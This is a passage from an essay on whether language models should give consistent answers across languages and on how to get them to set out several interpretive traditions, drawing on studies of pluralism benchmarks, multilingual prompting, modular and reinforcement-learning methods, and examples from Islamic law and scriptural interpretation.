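People who ask the same factual question deserve equally good answers. A Romanian who asks in Romanian about Romania's election shouldn't get a worse answer than someone who asks in Russian. This argument from equal treatment is decisive for settled facts. It is weaker for contested questions, because answers can differ in content and still be equally good.

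Honesty is another reason. People would distrust a politician who called a party pro-Russian in Kyiv and denied it in Paris without explaining the change of definition. A model that does the same misleads its readers in the same way, and few of them will check by asking again in another language.

Consistency could also protect people from propaganda. The results from 37 countries suggest that models favour a government most when they answer in the language of the people it rules, who may have few independent sources to compare. Waight and colleagues worry that models launder official messages by removing any sign of their source. But they also point out that a company could make the answers match, for example by translating every prompt behind the scenes, which would remove only "a visible symptom" of the influence. A consistent model can still be slanted, as Messing found with DeepSeek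 V4 Pro, which was overwhelmingly favourable to China in both Chinese and English.

Gupta, O'Shea and Barez (2025), in *VAL-Bench*, argue that a model should hold stable values, because contradictory judgements undermine trust and users may adopt them. Their benchmark contains about 115,000 pairs of prompts based on controversies on English Wikipedia. One prompt in a pair might ask the model to explain why it believes sweatshops harm workers, and the other why it believes they are a necessary part of development. An automated judge rates how far the two replies agree, from −2 to 2, and the average is converted to a score from 0 to 100. Claude Sonnet 4 scored 68, GPT-4o 25 and GPT-5's chat version 19. If the model refuses both prompts, the pair counts as fully consistent, which helped Claude Haiku 3.5 reach the top score of 69 while refusing 30% of prompts.

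A low score on VAL-Bench isn't necessarily a fault. The prompts ask for one side of an argument, and a model that supplies it may be following instructions, as steerable pluralism requires. But someone who switches from English to Spanish hasn't asked for a different opinion, so Gupta and colleagues' case for consistency is stronger between languages than between the framings they tested. Consistency alone doesn't show which answer the model should give, since a model can consistently express values that most people reject.

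### The case for answers that vary

With current training data, a single answer for the whole world would probably be based on English-language sources. A Danish reader who asks about abortion could then get an account of an American dispute that few Danes recognise. Local relevance is a good reason to vary examples, laws and institutions. An answer about car-free streets can reasonably use Paris as an example in French, and Barcelona or Bogotá in Spanish.

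Respect for traditions is a deeper reason not to treat every difference as a fault. Buyl and colleagues argue that neutrality is itself culturally defined, so forcing every model to be neutral could impose one society's view on others and invite political abuse. They suggest that a variety of models may be healthy and that governments could support local ones, drawing on the philosopher Chantal Mouffe, who wants democracies to let rival views compete openly.

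Their argument supports differences between models much better than it supports a single model that changes its position with the language. Someone who chooses a model from a French or Chinese company can learn who made it and take that into account, but a person who types in Ukrainian hasn't chosen a Ukrainian point of view and may not want one. Language is also an unreliable guide to a person's tradition. For example, the four schools of Islamic law all have answers in Arabic.

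### The same readings in every language

A compromise is to require the same facts and the same set of defensible readings in every language, but to let emphasis and examples vary. Under Overton pluralism, a single answer must include every defensible reading, and this rule extends that requirement across languages.

The rule handles both Narrative Monitor cases well. It counts Qwen's denial of the annulment as a fault, because the facts must match across languages. For the National Rally, it requires the French and Ukrainian answers to explain both senses of "pro-Russian" and what follows from each. Each answer could still begin with the sense more familiar to its readers, as long as it doesn't present that sense as the only one.

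Another of the September audits shows why examples shouldn't vary freely between languages. GPT-5.6 Sol, with search on, answered a question about Russian interference in French presidential elections. In English, Russian and German, it described attacks on prospective candidates for 2027. In French, it discussed Russian interference but left out these attacks in all three rounds. The question didn't name an election year, which may explain part of the difference, but French voters had the most use for those examples. A model may replace one example with another, but it shouldn't drop a fact that would change how readers judge the issue.

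Differences in emphasis between languages need a limit too. Suppose a Chinese answer about China's political system spends five paragraphs on the government's description of it as a democracy and one clause on the view that it is an autocracy, while the English answer does the reverse. Both answers would cover the same readings but leave readers with opposite impressions. The comparison that Waight and colleagues used can detect this. Graders see both answers in one language, without labels, and choose the one more favourable to the government. If they choose the Chinese answer about half the time, the emphasis is close enough, but if they choose it, for example, 75% of the time, the answers are slanted differently.

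The rule also depends on which sources the set of readings comes from. If the evaluator collects readings only from English sources and requires the same set in every language, any reading those sources omit will be missing from the set for every other language too. The set should combine readings from sources in all the languages under test, admitted under the same criteria. The Karaite reading would then have to appear in the English replies as well as the Hebrew ones, even if few English speakers know of it.

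Some tasks require a single answer. A self-driving car can't set out the arguments for saving each group, and a program that labels posts as hateful has to choose a label. The developer of such a system has to decide whose judgement it follows and disclose that decision. For many everyday questions, the user's location or stated tradition is a better basis for this decision than the language they write in. A Portuguese speaker who asks how an estate passes to the heirs might live in Lisbon or São Paulo, and a follow-up question can establish which.

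## Getting one model to set out several interpretive traditions

Requiring the same readings in every language achieves little if the model gives only one reading in each. Before fixing this, a developer has to find out whether the model can't produce the other readings or just leaves them out. A default answer, meaning the reply to a question with no further instructions, can't settle that. For example, most of the models that translated the Pali passages produced versions closest to one translator's, but nobody had asked them to translate in the manner of another.

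The developer can ask for a missing reading by name, ask for every reading a specialist would recognise, or show the model a few sample answers that cover several schools. If the reading appears and a specialist confirms it is accurate, the developer still has to get the model to include it in ordinary answers. If it never appears, the developer has to supply it through the prompt, web search or more training.

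### How preference training changed the default

Lake, Choi and Durrett (2024), in *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism*, compared the base version of Llama 2 7B with the chat version, which developers had trained further on human preferences. They asked each version 434 short controversial questions, five times each, and GPT-4 sorted the replies into "yes", "no", "both" and "other". Most of the base model's replies took one side. The chat model's replies were classed as "both" much more often, agreed more with each other across the five replies to a question, and were about eleven times as long.

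Lake and colleagues describe this as a move from distributional towards Overton pluralism, with a single answer that combined views replacing varied one-sided answers. They also checked whether the chat model had dropped useful content. When a base model's reply contained something new, GPT-4 usually rated that reply unhelpful, so they concluded that little of value had been lost. But an automated judge could also rate a sound minority reading as unhelpful because it was unfamiliar. Presenting both sides is also only sufficient when there are two, as in a yes-or-no question; an answer about four schools of law can present two sides and still omit a school.

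In a second experiment, the base model wrote replies very similar to the chat model's without any further training, using a prompt that contained sample answers and hints about the content. The hints gave away part of the answer, but the result still shows that a model's default reply can be a poor guide to what it is able to write.

Later work supports the finding that variety across replies falls. *Modular Pluralism* (Feng, Sorensen and colleagues, 2024) found that models with preference training were further from national survey results than the same models without it. The gain in Overton pluralism looks smaller in later tests. On OvertonBench, no model satisfied much more than 40% of the clusters of opinion, and coverage falls further when users reveal their own beliefs. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) describes models that pick one meaning for a term with several legitimate ones.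 Preference training probably taught models to present two sides of a familiar controversy, which is a much narrower skill than setting out several traditions.

### Asking outright for the range of readings

The simplest method is to give the model an instruction such as "Set out the main readings of this verse, say who holds each one and why, and don't choose between them."

*Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (Fu, Son and Bogunovic, 2026) measured how much it helps to ask a model explicitly for several perspectives. The test has 2,000 situations, each with at least five reference perspectives. The score, from 0 to 100, is a program's estimate of how well the reply expresses those perspectives. The program works by detecting whether one text implies another. The explicit request raised the score of Qwen3-8B from 21.0 to 27.3 and that of Llama 3.2 3B from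 17.4 to 21.2. GPT-5.4, a much stronger model, scored 39.2 with the request.

The typical failure is a reply that follows a template. When Feng and colleagues told models to reflect diverse values, many replies took the form "On one hand... on the other... therefore". That form has room for only two positions, which is too few when there are four schools, and it ends by choosing one even though nobody asked for a choice. Asking for a fixed number of readings avoids the template, but a model that has to list ten readings of a verse with three will probably invent some.

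### Naming a tradition and asking for its reading

A user can ask how a Maliki jurist would rule, then repeat the question for the other schools, instead of asking for the whole range at once. This can bring out a reading that a general request misses. But the user has to know which traditions exist, unless the developer builds the list into the product.

The name of a tradition can cover several readings, so "the Christian reading" of Isaiah could come from a Catholic commentary or a Baptist one. Razeghi proposes that a system declare an "artificial horizon", a written specification of the tradition, sources and assumptions behind its answers. Users could inspect this specification, and the system would log every change to it. A scripture assistant would name its denomination and commentaries at the start, then switch to another declared set on request so the reader could compare the two.

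When models fail at this, they typically caricature the group, because its name can trigger whatever the training text associates with it. *Benchmarking Pluralistic Alignment Through Persona-Conditioned Behavioral Evaluation* reports that some models drifted almost 12 percent from their baseline when given personas from different backgrounds. This shows that the personas changed the answers, but not that the new answers were closer to those of real people.

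#### Testing whether steering is faithful

Wu and Bodhwani give a test that separates the two. It compares the model's distance from the group's real answers before and after the prompt names the group:

Δ = D(P₀, P_H) − D(P_g, P_H)

P₀ is the model's distribution of answers with no group named, P_g is its distribution with group g named, and P_H is the distribution in a survey of that group. D is a distance measure, such as total variation. Δ is positive when naming the group brings the model's answers closer to the survey's.

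Suppose a city surveys residents with limited mobility about car-free streets, and three models start from the same default.

| | Broad expansion | Exemptions | No change | Distance from the group | Δ | Distance from the default |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Survey of the group | 30% | 50% | 20% | 0 | – | – |
| All three models, no group named | 70% | 20% | 10% | 0.40 | – | 0 |
| Model A, group named | 40% | 45% | 15% | 0.10 | +0.30 | 0.30 |
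| Model B, group named | 10% | 30% | 60% | 0.40 | 0 | 0.60 |
| Model C, group named | 0% | 20% | 80% | 0.60 | −0.20 | 0.70 |

The default's distance from the group is ½(0.40 + 0.30 + 0.10) = 0.40. Model B's distance after the group is named is ½(0.20 + 0.20 + 0.40), which is also 0.40. Model B moved twice as far from the default as Model A but came no closer to the group, because it went from exaggerating the group's support for expansion to exaggerating its opposition. An evaluator who measured only how much the answers changed would wrongly rank Model B above Model A.

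Evaluations should report Δ with the distance that remains. A model that starts 0.05 from the group can't improve by more than 0.05, while one that goes from 0.80 to 0.50 has the same Δ as Model A and still misrepresents the group badly. Wu and Bodhwani add that the improvement should survive rewordings of the condition and shouldn't damage unrelated abilities.

A school of law has documented rulings instead of survey shares, so Δ can be calculated as the drop in error rate. If a model gives the Maliki ruling on 25% of questions by default and on 60% when asked for it, its error rate falls from 0.75 to 0.40, and Δ is 0.35.

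#### Questions on which groups agree

Some stereotypes are hard to detect on questions that divide groups, because a shift towards the stereotype can also be a shift towards the group's real view. They are easier to detect on questions where groups agree. Suppose 80% of residents with limited mobility and 80% of other residents want libraries to open on Sundays, and a model answers yes 78% of the time. When the prompt names residents with limited mobility, the model's figure drops to 50%, perhaps because of a stereotype that they rarely go out. Its distance from the group rises from 0.02 to 0.30, though the survey shows no difference between the groups that would justify the change.

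As a control for the Sunni schools, evaluators could ask whether the five daily prayers are obligatory. All four schools hold that they are, so a model that invents a Maliki exception has learned to give the schools different answers without learning their positions.

The opposite error is to erase a real difference. If 40% of people in one country and 60% in another agree with a statement, a model that estimates 50% for both is off by only 10 percentage points in each case, but its estimates show no difference between the countries. Wu and Bodhwani point to a metric called Cultural Divergence Preservation, which measures whether a model flattens or exaggerates the differences between countries.

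### Asking in several languages and merging the answers

If answers vary with the language, a developer can try to turn that into an advantage. Wang, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Multilingual Prompting for Improving LLM Generation Diversity*, did so in three steps:

1. Write one version of the question for each language, with a cultural cue such as "You are a Chinese-speaking assistant", and translate it. A more detailed version adds a name, a birthplace and a favourite food.
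2. Put each version to the model separately and translate the replies into English.
3. Combine the replies by joining them together, summarising them or picking one at random.

The study used English, Chinese and Japanese, and covered social norms that between 25% and 75% of human annotators had agreed with. The model chose from four options, two agreeing with the norm and two disagreeing, each with a different reason. The table gives the entropy of GPT-4o's answers, from 0 (no variety) to 1 (maximum variety).

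| Method, with three replies per question | Variety of reasons | Variety of agree or disagree |
|---|---|---|
| English, reworded | 0.079 | 0.076 |
| English, high temperature | 0.161 | 0.128 |
| English, random personas | 0.166 | 0.150 |
| English, detailed cultural cues | 0.280 | 0.245 |
| Three languages, brief cue | 0.249 | 0.210 |
| Three languages, detailed cues | 0.300 | 0.247 |

Three replies to an agree-or-disagree question are either unanimous or split two to one. The best figure, 0.247, therefore means GPT-4o's replies split on roughly a quarter of the statements. Multilingual prompting tripled the variety, but three people chosen at random would still split much more often. If a share p of people agree, the chance of a split is 3p(1 − p), which is 56% when p is 25% and 75% when p is 50%.

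Most of the added diversity came from the cues. In pilot tests, Wang and colleagues found that changing the language without a cue didn't increase diversity, and with detailed cues GPT-4o varied almost as much in English as in three languages. The language affected accuracy more than diversity. When the model had to name Chinese people in various professions, with the same brief cue in both languages, human checkers could confirm 92 of 105 names from Chinese prompts but only 77 of 105 from English prompts. With detailed cues, they could confirm 97 from Chinese prompts and 85 from English ones.

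In *Language of Thought Shapes Output Diversity in Large Language Models*, Xu and Zhang (2026) changed the language of the model's reasoning instead. They started the reasoning with a short phrase in one of 15 languages, let the model continue, and then made it answer in English. This avoids translating the question or the replies, but the tester must be able to write into the model's reasoning. They compared the method with four others on questions from the World Values Survey, with 15 replies to each. Entropy is on a scale from 0 to 100.

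| Model | English reasoning | High temperature | Request for diversity | Question in 15 languages | Reasoning in 15 languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 40.0 | 39.0 | 52.7 | 52.0 | 59.0 |
| Qwen3-14B | 31.6 | 32.7 | 38.0 | 45.1 | 48.4 |
| Qwen3-32B | 40.1 | 43.6 | 53.4 | 46.1 | 50.4 |
| DeepSeek-8B | 52.3 | 60.1 | 54.7 | 67.2 | 73.3 |

Xu and Zhang write that mixing the reasoning languages consistently gave the most variety, but for Qwen3-32B a plain request for diversity produced more. In a separate test on open-ended questions, reasoning in languages other than English lowered answer quality by only one or two points out of 100.

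Both studies measure variety, which Xu and Zhang acknowledge is only a proxy for pluralism. Entropy rises when a model gives a second defensible reading, but also when it gives a wrong answer. Typically, the measure fails when answers vary without representing any tradition, or when answers in several languages all represent the same one. For example, replies in English, Hebrew and Arabic about boiling a kid in its mother's milk could all give the rabbinic reading.

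Merging the replies is another weak point. Wang and colleagues simply joined them, and say that other ways of combining them need more study. A reader would usually prefer a summary, but a summary can leave out interpretations.

### Combining specialised models

Feng and colleagues measured that loss in their own system, Modular Pluralism, which surrounds a large model with smaller "community" models. They made six of these by further training copies of Mistral 7B on left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning news and social media. Each community model comments on the user's question, and the large model then uses the comments in one of three ways:

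- For Overton pluralism, it summarises all of them in one answer.
- For steerable pluralism, it selects the comment that best reflects the perspective the user named, and answers on that basis.
- For distributional pluralism, it answers once for each comment, and the system averages the resulting probabilities using each community's share of the population.

Coverage of the values listed for each situation in the ValuePrism collection rose by an average of 68.5% over the baselines but was still low in absolute terms. ChatGPT's answers covered 29% of the values with the six political communities, and 38% after the researchers added communities trained on cultural texts from different continents.

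Steering improved modestly on American survey questions. When ChatGPT was the large model, its top answer matched the named group's most common answer 56.4% of the time, up from 53.1% with the best baseline. With Llama 2 13B, the match rate rose from 45.6% to 50.8%. Every condition named a group, so these results compare ways of steering and can't be used to calculate Δ, which requires the model's answers with no group named.

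On average, 51.2% of the community models' comments were reflected in the final answer. The share was higher for models trained on social media (57.7%) than for those trained on news (44.7%). About a third of the sentences in the final answers didn't come from any community model. The large model can therefore drop an interpretation that a specialised model supplied, or add one of its own, and a reader who sees only the final answer can't tell.

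The design lets developers add a model for a missing community without retraining the large model. Adding one trained on Asian or African cultural texts brought answers for countries in those regions 5% to 7% closer to survey results. But as Wu and Bodhwani point out, reweighting the components cannot restore a view that is missing from all of them. A team could train one model on Hanafi texts and another on Maliki texts, but it might not find enough digitised Karaite writing for a third. It would also help to show each community model's comments, labelled with the model's name, beside the summary.

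### Training for coverage

Fu and colleagues trained a single model to set out a range of views without being specifically asked to. They began with ValuePrism, removed near-duplicates and ensured that every situation had at least five distinct perspectives. They then trained the model in two stages. In the first, it learned from 16,000 examples to write a list of perspectives followed by a readable summary. The second stage used a form of reinforcement learning. The model wrote several answers to each question, a program gave each answer a reward, and the training made answers with above-average rewards more likely.

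The reward has three parts:

R = 1.5 × coverage + 0.3 × uniqueness + format

The program calculates coverage from the list, not the summary. Uniqueness is the share of listed perspectives that are distinct from each other. Format is worth up to 0.2, and an answer with near-duplicates loses 0.2. (The actual training awards the first two parts in steps, but the maximum values are the same.)

The matching is strict because a vague sentence can resemble several references. The program first masks words from the question, so shared vocabulary doesn't count. It then pairs a sentence with a reference only if each is the other's best match and their similarity passes a threshold, and it removes both before looking for the next pair. Without this rule, the score of a 3-billion-parameter model on questions with five perspectives fell from 54.6 to 39.4.

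Suppose there are five reference perspectives and an answer lists four. Three match references, and the fourth repeats one of those three. Coverage is 3/5, uniqueness is 3/4 and the format score is zero, so the reward is 0.9 + 0.225 + 0 = 1.125. Deleting the repetition raises the reward to 0.9 + 0.3 + 0.2 = 1.4. But the reward would also be 1.4 if the fourth perspective were invented and unlike the others. The formula doesn't penalise unsupported views, so training on it encourages coverage but not validity.

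| Model and method | Fu and colleagues' test (0–100) | OvertonBench questions (0–1) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, asked outright | 27.2 | 0.326 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, trained for coverage | 46.7 | 0.359 |
| Qwen3-8B, asked outright | 27.3 | 0.337 |
| Qwen3-8B, trained for coverage | 47.2 | 0.428 |
| Modular Pluralism with Qwen3-14B | 39.2 | 0.389 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, asked outright | 34.0 | 0.421 |
| GPT-5.4, asked outright | 39.2 | 0.441 |

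On Fu and colleagues' own test, the small trained models beat everything else, including GPT-5.4. Part of that lead probably arises because the training and test perspectives come from the same collection and share a style. On an adapted version of OvertonBench, which the training hadn't used, GPT-5.4 with a simple request came first and the gains from training were smaller. An automated judge scored those answers too, and a similar judge's ranking of all the models in the original OvertonBench study agreed poorly with people's.

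Models typically fail by padding their answers. Without the uniqueness reward, answers kept getting longer during training because more sentences meant more chances of a match. But raising the uniqueness weight from a fifth to a third of the coverage weight lowered the score on questions with five perspectives from 54.6 to 48.8.

A deeper limitation is that a model wrote the reference perspectives, which Fu and colleagues acknowledge may favour the values of majority groups. Training for coverage teaches a model the views on the reference list, so it gets no reward for giving the Karaite reading if the list omits it. For interpretive traditions, specialists would have to write the references, and the reward would have to penalise readings that no school holds.

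A developer with access to a strong current model should therefore first ask for the traditions by name in the prompt, then measure how much the answers still leave out. Training makes more sense for a small model, or for a product whose users won't think to ask.

### Judging whether a model widens or narrows interpretation

Even a complete list of readings may not show readers how to choose between them or why the text allows more than one. Several works from 2026 draw broader standards from hermeneutics, the theory of interpretation.

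Kommers, Ahnert and colleagues (2026) argue in *Computational Hermeneutics* that tests of cultural tasks should be iterative, include people, and measure the context as well as the output. On this view, one reply to one question about Isaiah is a weak basis for judging a model. A tester should also follow the exchange as the reader asks for more, and record who is asking and why. Zaghouani similarly wants evaluators to assess how a model structures the possible interpretations, as well as whether it is accurate.

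Razeghi offers the most detailed scheme, with six criteria for "hermeneutic quality". Here they are with Isaiah 7:14 as an example.

| Criterion | What to check | For Isaiah 7:14 |
|---|---|---|
| Part–whole integrity | Each claim follows from its source, and the whole keeps the structure of the argument | The reading of *almah* fits the rest of the chapter, where the child is a sign to King Ahaz |
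| Ambiguity sensitivity | The answer marks the exact points that the evidence leaves open | It marks the meaning of *almah* and the identity of the child |
| Plurality | Alternatives differ in their conclusions, evidence or assumptions | "A woman of Isaiah's time" and "Mary" count as two readings; "young woman" and "maiden" don't |
| Evidence and traceability | Every claim has a label for how well it is supported, and a passage that a reader can find | The Christian reading cites the verse in Matthew that applies the prophecy to Jesus |
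| Procedural reflexivity | The system criticises its draft and visibly repairs it | It finds that the draft cites no Jewish commentator, and adds one |
| User appropriation | Readers can contest the answer, change its assumptions and use it in their own reasoning | A reader can ask for different commentaries and see what changes |

The scheme is also meant to detect what Razeghi calls interpretive collapse, in which a person and a model settle on one reading before exploring the others. He presents the scheme as an agenda and hasn't tested it. A system could easily satisfy some of the criteria superficially, for instance by inserting a small error in each draft and then repairing it.

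An evaluator could test whether a model widens or narrows its readers' interpretations by asking volunteers to list the readings of a passage they consider defensible, before and after they read about it. Half the volunteers would read a model's answer, and the other half would read a page from a printed commentary. The model would have narrowed its readers' view if their second lists included fewer of the readings in the specialists' reference set than the other group's, or if they could give reasons for only one reading.

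Such a test also needs to allow for good readings that the specialists didn't expect. *From annotation to reasoning* (2026) proposes open assignments that literary scholars help to write, with several human answers as examples instead of a fixed answer key. Graders would judge an unexpected interpretation against the text and the task. The same work warns that a famous passage may only prompt a model to repeat commentary from its training data, which makes Isaiah 7:14 a poor choice for testing interpretation. It also suggests comparing answers based on the passage alone, the full text, and the full text with a search tool, to see what the extra context adds.

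### Objections to listing traditions

An answer that lists several schools of Islamic law can hide the disagreements within each one. "The Hanafi position" sounds like one opinion, but Abu Hanifa's two best-known students often disagreed with him, and later Hanafi jurists sometimes preferred their views. Any short answer has this problem, and adding schools makes it worse because each gets less space. Still, a reader learns more from four simplified schools than from one simplified school presented as Islamic law. The best solution is for the model to give the list first and the details on request. In the list, it can write "the standard Hanafi ruling" instead of "Hanafis believe" and mention an internal dispute when it would change what a person does.

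Outsiders' summaries may also misstate a tradition, even when every fact in them is correct. People often describe Karaites as literalists who reject tradition, although Karaite scholars also reason by analogy and give weight to inherited custom. A model trained mostly on what others have written about the Karaites will tend to repeat this description. Quoting the tradition's own texts and asking its members to check the result both help. Members may present their own wing as the whole tradition, so it is safer to ask two people from different parts of it. If nobody from the tradition has checked a summary, the answer can attribute it to its source, as in "according to a rabbinic encyclopedia".

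Many readers just want an answer. Someone with a funeral tomorrow needs to know whether to hold the prayer, and four rulings with their reasons may not help. But a single unexplained answer could be the ruling of a school the person doesn't follow. If the person has named a school, the model can give that school's ruling first and add one sentence saying that others differ. If not, it can ask which school the person follows. Where all the schools agree, it should say so. The full range of rulings is most useful to people who are studying a question or don't yet know that it is contested. Insisting on it with someone who has already chosen an authority would be a failure of steerable pluralism.

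### How a scholar would check an output

Razeghi's rule on evidence suggests a practical method: divide the answer into claims small enough for one passage to settle, and look for the passage. Suppose a model writes: "All four schools accept that the Prophet prayed for the Najashi. The Shafi'i and Hanbali schools therefore prescribe the funeral prayer for an absent person. The Hanafi and Maliki schools don't, because they consider the report unreliable." A specialist could mark it like this:

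| Claim | What the sources have | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| All four schools accept that the event happened | The Hanafi and Maliki founders called the prayer a privilege of the Prophet, which presupposes that it took place | Supported by implication |
| The Shafi'i and Hanbali schools prescribe the prayer | Both founders held this | Supported |
| They do so because of the Prophet's example | Both relied on two authentic reports of it | Supported |
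| The Hanafi and Maliki schools don't prescribe it | Both founders held this | Supported |
| They consider the report unreliable | They accepted the event and restricted it to the Prophet | Wrong |

The answer has full coverage and attributes every ruling correctly, but it misrepresents two schools. Its last claim also contradicts its first.

The rest of the check takes the scholar beyond the individual claims.

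1. Look for omissions that would change a ruling, such as a condition or an exception, and for important disagreement within the school.
2. Read the answer as a whole and judge whether it gives each school's reasons equal care. Two specialists from each school should do this separately and record where they disagree.
3. Ask the model to apply each school's reasoning to a case that the textbooks don't discuss. A model that has only memorised the rulings may give a conclusion that doesn't follow from the school's method.
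4. Repeat the question with new wording, in another language, and from a user who already favours one school. An accurate account that appears only in reply to a neutral English question won't reach most of the people who need it.
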